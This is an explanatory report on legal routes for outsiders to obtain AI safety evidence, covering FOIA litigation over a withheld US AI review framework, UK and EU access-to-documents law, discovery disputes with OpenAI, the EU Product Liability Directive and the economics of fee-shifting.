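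The nonprofit wanted to know those rules because officials had already used considerable power over AI releases. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. At first, only unnamed "trusted partners" regained access to one of them, Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). In July, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. Officials finished the review framework around the start of August and declined to publish it.

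Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), sent to four agencies on 7 August, asked for the framework's text and the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. It also asked which companies were taking part in each programme, which the government had invited or considered, and what law authorised each programme.

Agencies can easily delay a request. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to speed up the request and appealed the next day. Commerce's bureau and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked Protect Democracy to deliver the request by other means, which restarted the office's response period on 25 August.

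The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) did have a backlog, reporting 144 overdue requests for April to June, down from the 239 it had reported for the previous quarter. In those three months it received only 13 new requests and processed 110. These figures suggest a small office that was catching up. Its excuse is therefore plausible for the broader parts of the request but weak for the framework's text, which was a single finished document.

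Protect Democracy asked the court to order an adequate search by 15 September and the release of the records, with a Vaughn index, by 30 September. Some legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information were due to expire that day, and the administration had acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE depended on them. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that Congress should see the programme's terms before deciding whether to renew those protections. It also argued that new models were already going through the secret review, so a judgment after the usual delays would come too late to inform anyone about them.

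The complaint points out that within about six weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and outside evaluators had published their own analysis. Yet evaluators working on the problem still couldn't tell whether the federal review tested for that kind of failure.

### What the government withheld

On 15 September, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. It still asked for the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, and the GOLD EAGLE terms that the government had given to companies. It replaced its broader questions about participating companies with a request for documents identifying the trusted partners. Narrowing a request usually speeds up the search and leaves the agency less excuse for delay, but the requester may give up useful records.

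The agencies replied on 30 October that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. Protect Democracy has posted the letter and the Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, lists the index's entries. The Information separately reported the refusal.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
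|---|---|---|
| The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by statute), 5 (internal or privileged) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, offered as the record of legal authority | 7 | 5 (internal or privileged) |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by statute), 4 (confidential commercial) |

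The claim that the framework is classified looks open to challenge. An unnamed White House official had told Axios in August that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would broadcast them to everyone. The executive order calls for classified benchmarks but not a classified framework. Companies invited to the White House had agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). This isn't conclusive, because an anonymous remark doesn't bind the government in court, and officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it. But a judge could ask who classified the framework, when, and whether the company staff who read it had security clearances.

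Exemption 5 also fits the framework badly. Its protection for deliberations doesn't normally cover a policy officials have adopted. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final decisions. But in 2013, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid because the White House had distributed it widely within the government. Sharing the AI framework with private companies would seem to weaken the claim further.

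For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Rules written by officials and a list of approved customers don't obviously fit that description. In an earlier case about intelligence records, a judge could consider Exemptions 1 and 3 together because both depended on whether release would reveal intelligence sources or methods (Justice Department's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025)). The cybersecurity statute protects something different, so the government will probably need a separate argument for Exemption 3.

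The government has a better case for withholding the trusted partners' names under Exemption 4. It says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that AI companies supplied, and companies typically keep such lists private. Protect Democracy can reply that the public wants to know whom the government approved, which is an official decision and not just a fact about a company's customers. The draft executive order is probably the hardest record to obtain, because Exemption 5 most clearly protects drafts and legal advice.

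The index lists no record described as terms for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. The agencies may have given companies no written terms, or they may not have searched in the right places. Protect Democracy can ask the court to order the agencies to explain how they searched.

Although the government refused the request in full, the index shows that officials were sending companies the names of trusted partners by 25 June, more than five weeks before they finished the framework. The index also gives Protect Democracy the title, date and length of the document it wants. California's SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe what they redact from a report, but no outsider can take that description to a judge.

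Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of 6 November. The agencies took 12 weeks to respond in full, which is quick for a contested FOIA request, but by then the deadline that Protect Democracy cared most about had passed. Outside the lawsuit, Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had called on the White House to publish the framework.

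A request for developers' test results would face more obstacles. Officials could say that results from classified benchmarks are also classified, and the developer could sue to stop their release. A requester might do better to ask for the government's agreement with a developer, the dates of the government's tests, or an unclassified conclusion written by government staff. Those records wouldn't allow the requester to rerun a test, but they could show whether a developer's public account of government testing was accurate.

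### Requests in Britain

Under British and EU public-records laws, unlike under FOIA, a strong enough public interest can sometimes justify releasing material that would harm a company's commercial interests. This could help outsiders get safety information.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Almost anyone | Anyone | EU citizens and residents, and organisations based in the EU |
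| Normal deadline | 20 working days | 20 working days | 15 working days |
| Who reviews a refusal from outside | Federal judge | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman |
| Can the public interest outweigh commercial harm? | No | Usually | Yes |

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which answers requests for the institute's records. The department can refuse on grounds that include national security, commercial interests and the confidentiality of information it received from others. A requester who disagrees normally asks the department to review its decision and then complains, free of charge, to the Information Commissioner. The Commissioner can see the disputed material and order its release, and either side can appeal to a tribunal.

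For example, in 2005 a manager at Health Protection Scotland asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, for the exact location and technical details of every mobile-phone mast in the UK. Network operators had given Ofcom the data voluntarily, and Ofcom published it only through a website where people could look up masts in a particular area. Ofcom refused to release the full dataset, arguing that this would endanger public security and harm the operators' intellectual property.

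The Information Commissioner ordered Ofcom to release the data, and the tribunal agreed. It accepted that both of Ofcom's concerns were genuine but found that neither alone outweighed the public interest in disclosure. Ofcom argued that the tribunal should have weighed the two concerns together, and the UK Supreme Court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2011, more than six years after the request, that court agreed that an authority may weigh the harms together. An official withholding an AI test report could therefore combine a modest security risk with a modest commercial one.

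The manager also had an advantage that most people asking about AI wouldn't have, because radio emissions count as environmental information, and the rules for such information override other laws that forbid disclosure. Ofcom can refuse ordinary requests under a section of the Communications Act 2003 that generally forbids it to disclose what it learns about a business through its legal powers unless the business consents. The public interest can't override that ban, so a researcher who asked Ofcom for a chatbot company's confidential risk assessment would probably fail.

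The AI Security Institute isn't subject to the same ban, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic declined to submit a model in September 2026, and other developers might do the same if they expected their results to become public. The department could argue that losing access to models would harm public safety more than publishing one report would help it. That argument is weaker for a finished report on an old model than for live tests of a new one.

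### Documents held by the European Commission

The EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written. These can include information from AI developers, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand it from developers of general-purpose models. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable models have also agreed to send the Commission their safety frameworks and model reports.

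A requester who receives a refusal must first ask the Commission to reconsider. She can then go to the General Court, which can annul the refusal, or complain to the European Ombudsman, who can only make recommendations. The Commission can refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. This override does not apply if release would harm public security. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information obtained under the Act.

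EU courts allow the Commission to presume that releasing certain categories of documents, such as merger and cartel case files, would do harm. The Commission then doesn't have to examine each document or give the requester anything like a Vaughn index. It could argue for a similar presumption about its AI investigations, and if the courts agreed, a requester would have to challenge the refusal without knowing what the file contained.

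A ruling about medicines gives requesters a better precedent. The European Medicines Agency decided to release most of a clinical study report that PTC Therapeutics had submitted for a muscular dystrophy drug. PTC sued, claiming that the whole report was confidential. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the agency's decision because PTC hadn't shown how releasing specific passages would harm it.

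A developer's report on its model resembles a clinical study report because both contain a company's own evidence about the safety of its product. But the medicines agency wanted to publish, and the court decided only that it was allowed to. If the Commission refused to release a developer's report, the requester would have to persuade a court that the refusal was unlawful.

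## What happens when a developer withholds evidence in a lawsuit?

Someone who sues an AI developer can demand records from the company's own files, including records that no law requires it to publish and no government holds. American lawyers call this stage "discovery". A developer can usually ignore a researcher's letter without penalty, but it can lose the case if it disobeys a discovery order. The EU has a narrower rule for people injured by defective products, and it will cover software released after 9 December 2026. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups can't use either procedure unless they have a legal claim of their own.

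### Starting a case without the evidence

A claimant has to make a believable claim before seeing the developer's records. Michael Lines, a Californian who survived a suicide attempt, sued OpenAI over conversations in which he says ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. He already had the conversations and quotes them in his complaint. He also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week. He still has to prove this, and the proof is probably in OpenAI's test logs and its managers' messages from before the release. Discovery would let him request both.

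A state may start with the same disadvantage. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. In the complaint, the office claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", the usual formula for things a party believes but may not yet be able to prove.

Discovery can also start late. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

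### From a request to a sanction

Lines and Florida both sued in state courts, where the discovery rules resemble the federal ones. Under the federal rules, a claimant can ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. She doesn't have to name a particular document, so she could ask, for example, for every test of how a model responded to suicidal users.

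The developer normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and say whether it is withholding anything. It must list any documents it considers privileged, much as a government agency does in a Vaughn index. The claimant can also question a company representative under oath, and the company must prepare that person on the topics the claimant has chosen.

If the developer still refuses to hand over the evidence, the plaintiff must first try to resolve the dispute with it directly. She can then file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order the developer to produce the evidence. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, often decides the motion, and either side can file objections to the ruling with the district judge in charge of the case. The losing side usually pays the other side's costs for the motion.

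Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge punish a party that disobeys the order. The table shows how the main sanctions could apply in an imagined lawsuit over a failed safeguard.

| Sanction | Possible effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| Take facts as established | The jury must accept that the developer knew the safeguard was failing |
| Bar arguments or evidence | The developer can't argue that it tested the safeguard properly |
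| Strike out a defence | The developer loses that defence altogether |
| Pause the case | Little, if the developer benefits from delay |
| Enter a default judgment | The claimant wins without a trial on who was responsible |
| Hold the developer in contempt | The court can fine it until it obeys |

The Supreme Court approved the first of these sanctions in *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982). Foreign insurers claimed a court in Pennsylvania had no jurisdiction over them, but repeatedly failed to produce records of the policies they had sold there. The trial judge therefore treated the court's jurisdiction as established. The Supreme Court reasoned that a judge may take such a refusal as an admission that the defence has no merit, as long as the sanction is fair and concerns the same issue as the missing evidence.

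Judges have less freedom to punish a developer when electronic records no longer exist. Since 2015, the Federal Judicial Center explains, they have first had to find that the developer had a duty to preserve the records, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the claimant cannot replace them. Even then, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the developer meant to deprive the claimant of them. A developer that carelessly deletes its logs may therefore do better than one that keeps them and refuses to hand them over, so a claimant should send a demand to preserve evidence early, as the 15 attorneys general did after the Hugging Face attack.

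### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The best-documented discovery dispute with an AI developer is about copyright. The New York Times and other news publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles and wanted records of users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. Someone suing over an injury might need similar records to find out how often a safeguard had failed.

In July 2025, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York to order OpenAI to produce 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted, while reserving the right to ask for more. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that a claimant might distrust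 such an offer because the company would control the search, so the other side couldn't check whether the results were complete or test a different theory.

On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In its appeal to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing so much private information was disproportionate and that Wang had given too little weight to users' privacy. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order protected users well enough, and that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he wrote that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

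The publishers won, but it took them almost six months to establish their right to a sample whose size OpenAI had proposed itself.

OpenAI successfully resisted a different demand. In a dispute about two datasets built from books downloaded from a pirate library, Wang had ruled that OpenAI gave up legal privilege over some messages from 2022. eDiscovery Today's *Order is “Clearly Erroneous”* (2026) reports that Stein overturned this ruling in February. A judge may therefore give a claimant access to millions of user conversations and still protect a company's discussions with its lawyers.

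In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Comparing conversations from before and after the filter could help show whether it works, and few outsiders get the data to do this.

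The publishers also wanted to know how OpenAI had tested the filter, and in January they questioned the company's representative, Vinnie Monaco. They complained that he couldn't estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on the filter, according to a later order by Magistrate Judge Wang (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright lawsuits, reports that Wang had already found that Monaco "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that his answers and a pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning. Monaco had to testify again.

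### What the publishers allege

After the second round of questioning, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. In their July 2026 memorandum, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its training data. They also claim that OpenAI already had searchable collections of conversations without identifying details, so the publishers should never have had to settle for 20 million conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI hid its search ability for two years. According to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unusable for analysis.

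Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* that the publishers want money and special instructions to the jury. They also accuse OpenAI of destroying millions of conversations. OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the publishers were trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. In August it opposed the motion, denying that it had misrepresented its abilities or broken an order to preserve evidence. Moreno (2026) notes in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that the sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, which would make it harder for the company to argue that ChatGPT rarely copies articles.

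No court appears to have ruled on the motion, so the only firm findings against OpenAI are that its witness was inadequately prepared and that his questioning was obstructed. The publishers learned of the search ability they describe only because they could question him twice, and a claimant with less money might have accepted the first answer.

### Why the public may never see the evidence

Obtaining a document in discovery doesn't make it public. Judges can issue protective orders, which limit who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it. In large cases, the two sides usually agree on an order that lets each mark its own documents as confidential. The strictest category may be open only to outside lawyers and experts, so an injured person might not be allowed to read some of the evidence in her own case.

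In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a protective order that stopped a newspaper from publishing information about a religious group's donors. The newspaper had obtained the information while defending itself in a libel case. It could still publish the same facts if it found them independently.

Documents mostly become public when a party files them with the court or shows them at trial. If the case settles first, the claimant usually has to return or destroy them. Parts of filed documents can also be withheld from the public. The public copy of the publishers' sanctions motion omits what Monaco admitted, and Wang's order has blacked-out passages about the contents of OpenAI's filter.

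Evidence disclosed in one lawsuit can help other claimants. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read from his private journal to a jury during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Florida's attorney general then quoted the journal from press reports, and the publishers obtained a court order for parts of it.

A dispute over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how a judge decides what to keep secret. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including six children. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI and Altman in California. OpenAI had banned one of Van Rootselaar's accounts for violent content in June 2025 without telling the police. The claimants allege this was negligent. OpenAI has said the conversations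 did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk.

OpenAI asked the court to seal the parts of the lawsuits that described the ChatGPT conversations. It cited a Canadian police investigation, privacy considerations in British Columbia and a US law on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and much of the information had already appeared in the press. She allowed OpenAI to hide only a person's name and usable instructions for making weapons, and ordered the rest made public by 8 December.

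Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the stored-communications law applied to ChatGPT, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports. If other judges agree, developers will find it harder to cite that law when claimants ask for conversations. But Corley was ruling on text in court filings, which the public has a right to see unless there is good reason for secrecy. OpenAI's internal discussions about whether to call the police would have much stronger protection until someone filed them in court.

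An unusual Florida law, the Sunshine in Litigation Act, forbids state courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard", which can include a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. Journalists and others who are substantially affected can contest such an order. If a court accepted that a chatbot was a public hazard, these outsiders could use the Act to seek safety records from Florida's case.

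### How Europe's new product law treats refusal

Most EU countries have no equivalent of American discovery, so an injured person may have to prove her case without the developer's files. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, should make her case easier to prove. It treats software as a product, whether users install it or access it online, and makes AI developers liable as manufacturers. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the developer was careless.

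Under Article 9, a claimant can ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The developer must then provide the relevant evidence at its disposal. It may have to compile a new document from existing data, so it can't refuse just because it never wrote a summary of its tests. The court can also require it to present the evidence in a form the claimant can understand.

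The court may order only disclosure that is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets. It can restrict who reads a document or attends a hearing, or provide a redacted version. A genuine trade secret can therefore narrow disclosure but doesn't automatically defeat the request.

If the developer fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, Article 10 obliges a European court to presume that the product was defective, whereas an American judge may choose a milder sanction under Rule 37. The developer can still try to rebut the presumption. A European court can also presume a defect after full disclosure if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A developer therefore gains less by handing over a mass of files that nobody can interpret.

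### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a health chatbot in the EU in March 2027. It tells a woman with kidney disease to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and she suffers permanent damage. She sues the developer for €300,000. Her evidence is the conversation, her medical records and an expert who got the same advice in six of 20 attempts. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the developer to disclose its tests of the chatbot's advice about doses.

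The table shows what the developer can expect to pay, using invented chances that she will win.

| Developer's choice | If the tests found the problem | If the tests were reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 80% chance: €240,000 | 10% chance: €30,000 |
| Refuse, with no presumption | 20% chance: €60,000 | 20% chance: €60,000 |
| Refuse, with the presumption | 85% chance: €255,000 | 85% chance: €255,000 |

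Refusing to disclose would save a developer with bad results €180,000 if there were no presumption, but with the presumption it costs €15,000 more than disclosing. The claimant's chance of winning is still below 100% because she must prove that she was injured and that the advice caused the injury, although the court can also presume the causal link if her injury is typical of the defect. A developer with reassuring results would be foolish to refuse, so a refusal looks even more suspicious.

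But the presumption can't cost the developer more than the claim is worth. If its test results would help other injured users sue, it might prefer to lose this case and keep the results secret. In the example, an extra €15,000 of expected liability in other cases would cancel the advantage of disclosing. Strict confidentiality makes disclosure more likely by reducing the developer's risk, but it also keeps the results from the chatbot's other users.

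### Who can use the directive

The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Somebody who lost a job because of a biased hiring system, or whose privacy a chatbot violated, would have to sue under another law. The European Commission proposed separate disclosure rules for lawsuits over harm from high-risk AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

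A claimant also has to sue the company that has the evidence. If a small firm built the health chatbot on another company's model, the firm may not have the original safety tests. The claimant could also sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer might reply that the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so bad advice can't be a defect. She could answer that the software that produced the advice is a product. Courts haven't settled this yet.

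The new rules don't cover products already on the market by 9 December 2026, but a substantial later update can count as a new product. Because developers often replace their models, the directive should soon apply to most models in use.

EU countries have until the same date to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. She might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. An injured person should therefore check which rules are in force in her country before relying on the presumption.

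## Who pays for a challenge, and does shifting the cost help?

A requester with a good case may never bring it, because she pays for the lawsuit while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a law let outsiders sue a developer over an unjustified refusal. A small research nonprofit wants a test result that is worth $150,000 to it and, say, $2 million to the public. The lawsuit would cost the nonprofit $200,000 and the developer $300,000, and the nonprofit has a 60% chance of winning. The public would gain $1.2 million on average from a case that costs the two sides a total of $500,000. But the nonprofit can expect a benefit of only $90,000, so it won't spend $200,000 unless somebody else might pay.

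### Three cost rules

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. This is known as the American rule. In English courts, the loser generally pays for both sides (Brown 2005, *A Primer on the Law of Attorney's Fees Under § 1988*). Under one-way cost-shifting, the developer pays the requester's costs if it loses, but the requester doesn't pay the developer's costs if she loses. The Congressional Research Service's *Awards of Attorneys' Fees by Federal Courts and Federal Agencies* counts roughly two hundred statutory exceptions to the American rule. Most such exceptions favour successful plaintiffs, according to Percival and Miller's *The Role of Attorney Fee Shifting in Public Interest Litigation*.

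The table shows what the nonprofit would pay under each rule.

| Rule | Cost if it wins (60%) | Cost if it loses (40%) | Expected cost | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | −$110,000 |
| Loser pays | $0 | $500,000 | $200,000 | −$110,000 |
| One-way cost-shifting | $0 | $200,000 | $80,000 | +$10,000 |

At a 60% chance of winning, only one-way cost-shifting makes the lawsuit worthwhile for the nonprofit. Under that rule, a 57% chance is enough. If each side pays its own costs, the nonprofit shouldn't sue even if it is certain to win, because it would spend $200,000 to gain $150,000. Loser-pays happens to have the same expected cost at 60%. Above 60%, the nonprofit does better under loser-pays than if each side pays, but the lawsuit becomes worthwhile only at about 77%.

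These averages make loser-pays look more attractive than it would be to a small organisation. Owing $500,000 might put the nonprofit out of business, so it could reasonably decline to sue even if its chance of losing were much lower than 40%.

The choice of rule depends partly on the purpose of cost-shifting. Hooper and Davis (2014), in *A Tiger with No Teeth*, list six reasons for it, including fairness to the winner, deterrence, and the public usefulness of private lawsuits. Fairness to the winner supports loser-pays, since a developer that was right to refuse has also spent money on lawyers. Public usefulness supports one-way cost-shifting, because when a requester wins a document, other people can use it for free.

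### When an agency gives in before judgment

Under FOIA, a judge may order the government to pay a successful requester's legal fees but doesn't have to. In practice, a requester who loses doesn't pay the government's legal fees, although she may occasionally have to pay minor court costs. The Department of Justice's guide to the law divides the decision on a requester's fees into two steps. She must first be eligible, meaning she has "substantially prevailed". The judge then decides whether she is entitled to the money, based on factors such as the public benefit of the records, any commercial motive, and whether the agency had a reasonable basis for withholding them.

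Until 2001, nearly every federal appeals court accepted the "catalyst theory", which let a plaintiff recover legal fees if her lawsuit had caused the other side to change its position. The Supreme Court rejected the theory by a 5–4 vote in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001). A company that ran care homes had challenged a state rule requiring residents to be able to leave a burning building unaided. The state legislature repealed the rule, which ended the case, and the company asked for its fees. The Court held that, under the civil-rights statutes at issue, a plaintiff must win a judgment or a court-approved settlement to recover fees. The D.C. Circuit (2008) recalled that a federal appeals court had applied the same reasoning to FOIA in 2002.

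An agency could now resist a lawsuit for two years, release the records just before it lost, and owe nothing. Albiston and Nielsen (2007) call this "strategic capitulation" in *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights*. In the worked example, this tactic would undo one-way cost-shifting. If the developer always released the test result when it was about to lose, the nonprofit would pay $200,000 whether or not it got the document, just as it would if each side paid its own costs.

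The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Supreme Court to let FOIA requesters keep the catalyst theory, but the Court declined to hear the case. Congress restored the theory for FOIA in 2007. A requester now substantially prevails if the agency makes "a voluntary or unilateral change in position" and the requester's claim is "not insubstantial".

A 2012 case summarized by the Department of Justice shows how shifting the cost can help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, sued the Department of Homeland Security, which released five documents after the lawsuit began. The judge ruled for Homeland Security but still awarded the nonprofit its legal fees, because the department had no other plan to release those documents and the lawsuit had apparently prompted it to do so.

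But an agency that releases a document during a lawsuit doesn't always have to pay the requester's legal fees. A requester named Brayton sued the US Trade Representative for a classified trade agreement with the EU. While the case was pending, the EU agreed to its release, and the agency declassified it and sent it to him. The trial judge denied him fees under the two-step test, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2011 because the agency had been legally right to withhold the agreement while it was classified. Protect Democracy could face the same problem if the White House declassifies and releases its AI review framework during the current lawsuit. Its claim to fees could then depend on whether officials had properly classified the framework.

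Legislators who want to let people sue for AI safety information would need to copy the 2007 wording rather than just promise legal fees to the "prevailing party". In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court denied fees to Virginia drivers who had won a preliminary injunction against a law on licence suspensions, because the state repealed the law before a final judgment. If an AI law used the "prevailing party" wording, a developer that lost the first hearing could release the report to avoid paying the requester's fees.

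### What FOIA doesn't pay for

A requester who represents herself can recover expenses such as the filing fee but gets nothing for her time, even if she is a lawyer. A nonprofit that uses its own staff lawyers can recover attorney fees. Courts generally don't award fees for work done before the lawsuit, such as drafting the request and appealing within the agency.

Another exclusion would matter more in a case about a developer's records. If the developer joins the lawsuit to oppose release, the requester has to answer its arguments as well as the agency's. The D.C. Circuit has held that the government doesn't owe fees for disputes with third parties over points the government didn't raise. A federal judge in New York took a different view in 2019 and awarded fees to requesters who had to defend their victory on appeal after the government stopped fighting and other parties continued. In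 Washington, where many FOIA cases take place, a developer could therefore add to a requester's legal bill without anyone having to reimburse her.

Americans for Prosperity's *Mandatory attorney's fees* argues that fees should be mandatory because judges can refuse them even after finding that an agency broke the law, and few lawyers will work for the chance of an award alone. The worked example supports the campaign group's argument, since the nonprofit would need to be about 92% sure of recovering its costs after a win for the lawsuit to be worthwhile. If judges awarded fees in only half of successful cases, its expected cost would rise from $80,000 to $140,000.

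### Discovery, Berlin and SB 53

A claimant who sues a developer over an injury already has some protection against the cost of a wrongful refusal. Under Rule 37, a judge who grants a motion to compel must normally make the developer, its lawyer or both pay the claimant's reasonable expenses for that motion. The same applies if the developer hands over the evidence after the claimant files the motion. If the judge denies the motion, the claimant normally pays the developer's expenses.

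This loser-pays rule covers only one dispute within a lawsuit, and each side still pays its own costs for the rest of the case unless another law provides otherwise. A developer owes nothing if its objection was "substantially justified", which roughly means that a reasonable person could have thought it correct. Since courts have decided few cases about AI evidence, a developer can often lose on a new privacy or secrecy argument without owing anything.

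In Germany, the losing side pays the costs of the whole lawsuit, so X had to pay for both rounds of the Berlin case it lost over data on the Hungarian election. Under the same rule, Democracy Reporting International would normally have owed X's costs when it lost the earlier case about the German election.

Limiting legal costs can help a requester more than a favourable rule about who pays them. Loser-pays is less risky in Germany than in the worked example because the law limits what the loser owes. Statutory tables set court fees and recoverable lawyers' fees according to the value of the dispute. A requester can therefore estimate the other side's bill before she sues, and a company that hires more expensive lawyers must pay the difference itself. If similar tables held each side's costs to $20,000, the nonprofit's expected cost under loser-pays would fall from $200,000 to $16,000, and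 the lawsuit would easily be worthwhile.

Democracy Reporting International also had help from GFF and the law firm Hausfeld, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues. A researcher without that help might not have risked a second lawsuit after losing the first.

California's SB 53 shifts costs only for whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that an employee responsible for handling critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against her for reporting a danger, and may recover damages and legal fees. This could help outsiders indirectly. If a developer redacted a failed test without a good reason, such an employee could tell the attorney general with less fear of having to pay for a lawsuit over her dismissal. But an outsider who requests the redacted passage can't use this provision.

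California also has a general law that awards fees for lawsuits that enforce important public rights. Albiston and Nielsen note that the state's Supreme Court kept the catalyst theory for this law after *Buckhannon*. Someone who brought a successful suit over a redaction might therefore recover her costs, but finding a right to sue is the harder problem.

### Does fee recovery change behaviour?

Researchers have studied how fee rules affect who sues and how agencies answer requests. None of the evidence comes from AI developers.

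In 2004, Albiston and Nielsen surveyed American public-interest law organisations about *Buckhannon*, using a random sample from a list of 4,588 possible organisations. They got answers from 221, or 82% of those that fit their definition. Of the 221, 35% said the decision had made it harder to pursue their goals, and only one said it had made this easier.

The complaints came mostly from groups that try to change policy rather than win damages. The odds of reporting harm were nearly three times as high for an organisation that devoted 80% of its legal work to policy cases as for one that devoted 20%. This fits the theory, because a defendant can end a policy case by changing the policy but can't so easily end a claim for money. A requester who wants a document is in the same position as these groups.

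Some respondents said they now took fewer cases or struggled to find outside lawyers. Several organisations said they kept fighting for a judgment instead of settling because they needed one to recover their fees, although the Supreme Court had expected *Buckhannon* to encourage settlements. These are the organisations' own accounts, and Albiston and Nielsen don't claim to know how many cases or how much money the organisations lost because of the decision. The survey is reasonable evidence that fee rules influence which lawsuits people bring, but it doesn't show how large that influence is.

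*Bigger Stick, Better Compliance?* (Cuillier, 2019) provides the main evidence on agencies. Cuillier analysed 7,125 public-records requests that people sent to state agencies between 2014 and 2017 through MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps with such requests. He measured a state's compliance as the share of requests its agencies completed. Compliance averaged 45% in the 21 states (counting Washington, D.C.) where judges had to award fees to successful requesters and 39% in the other 30, a statistically significant difference.

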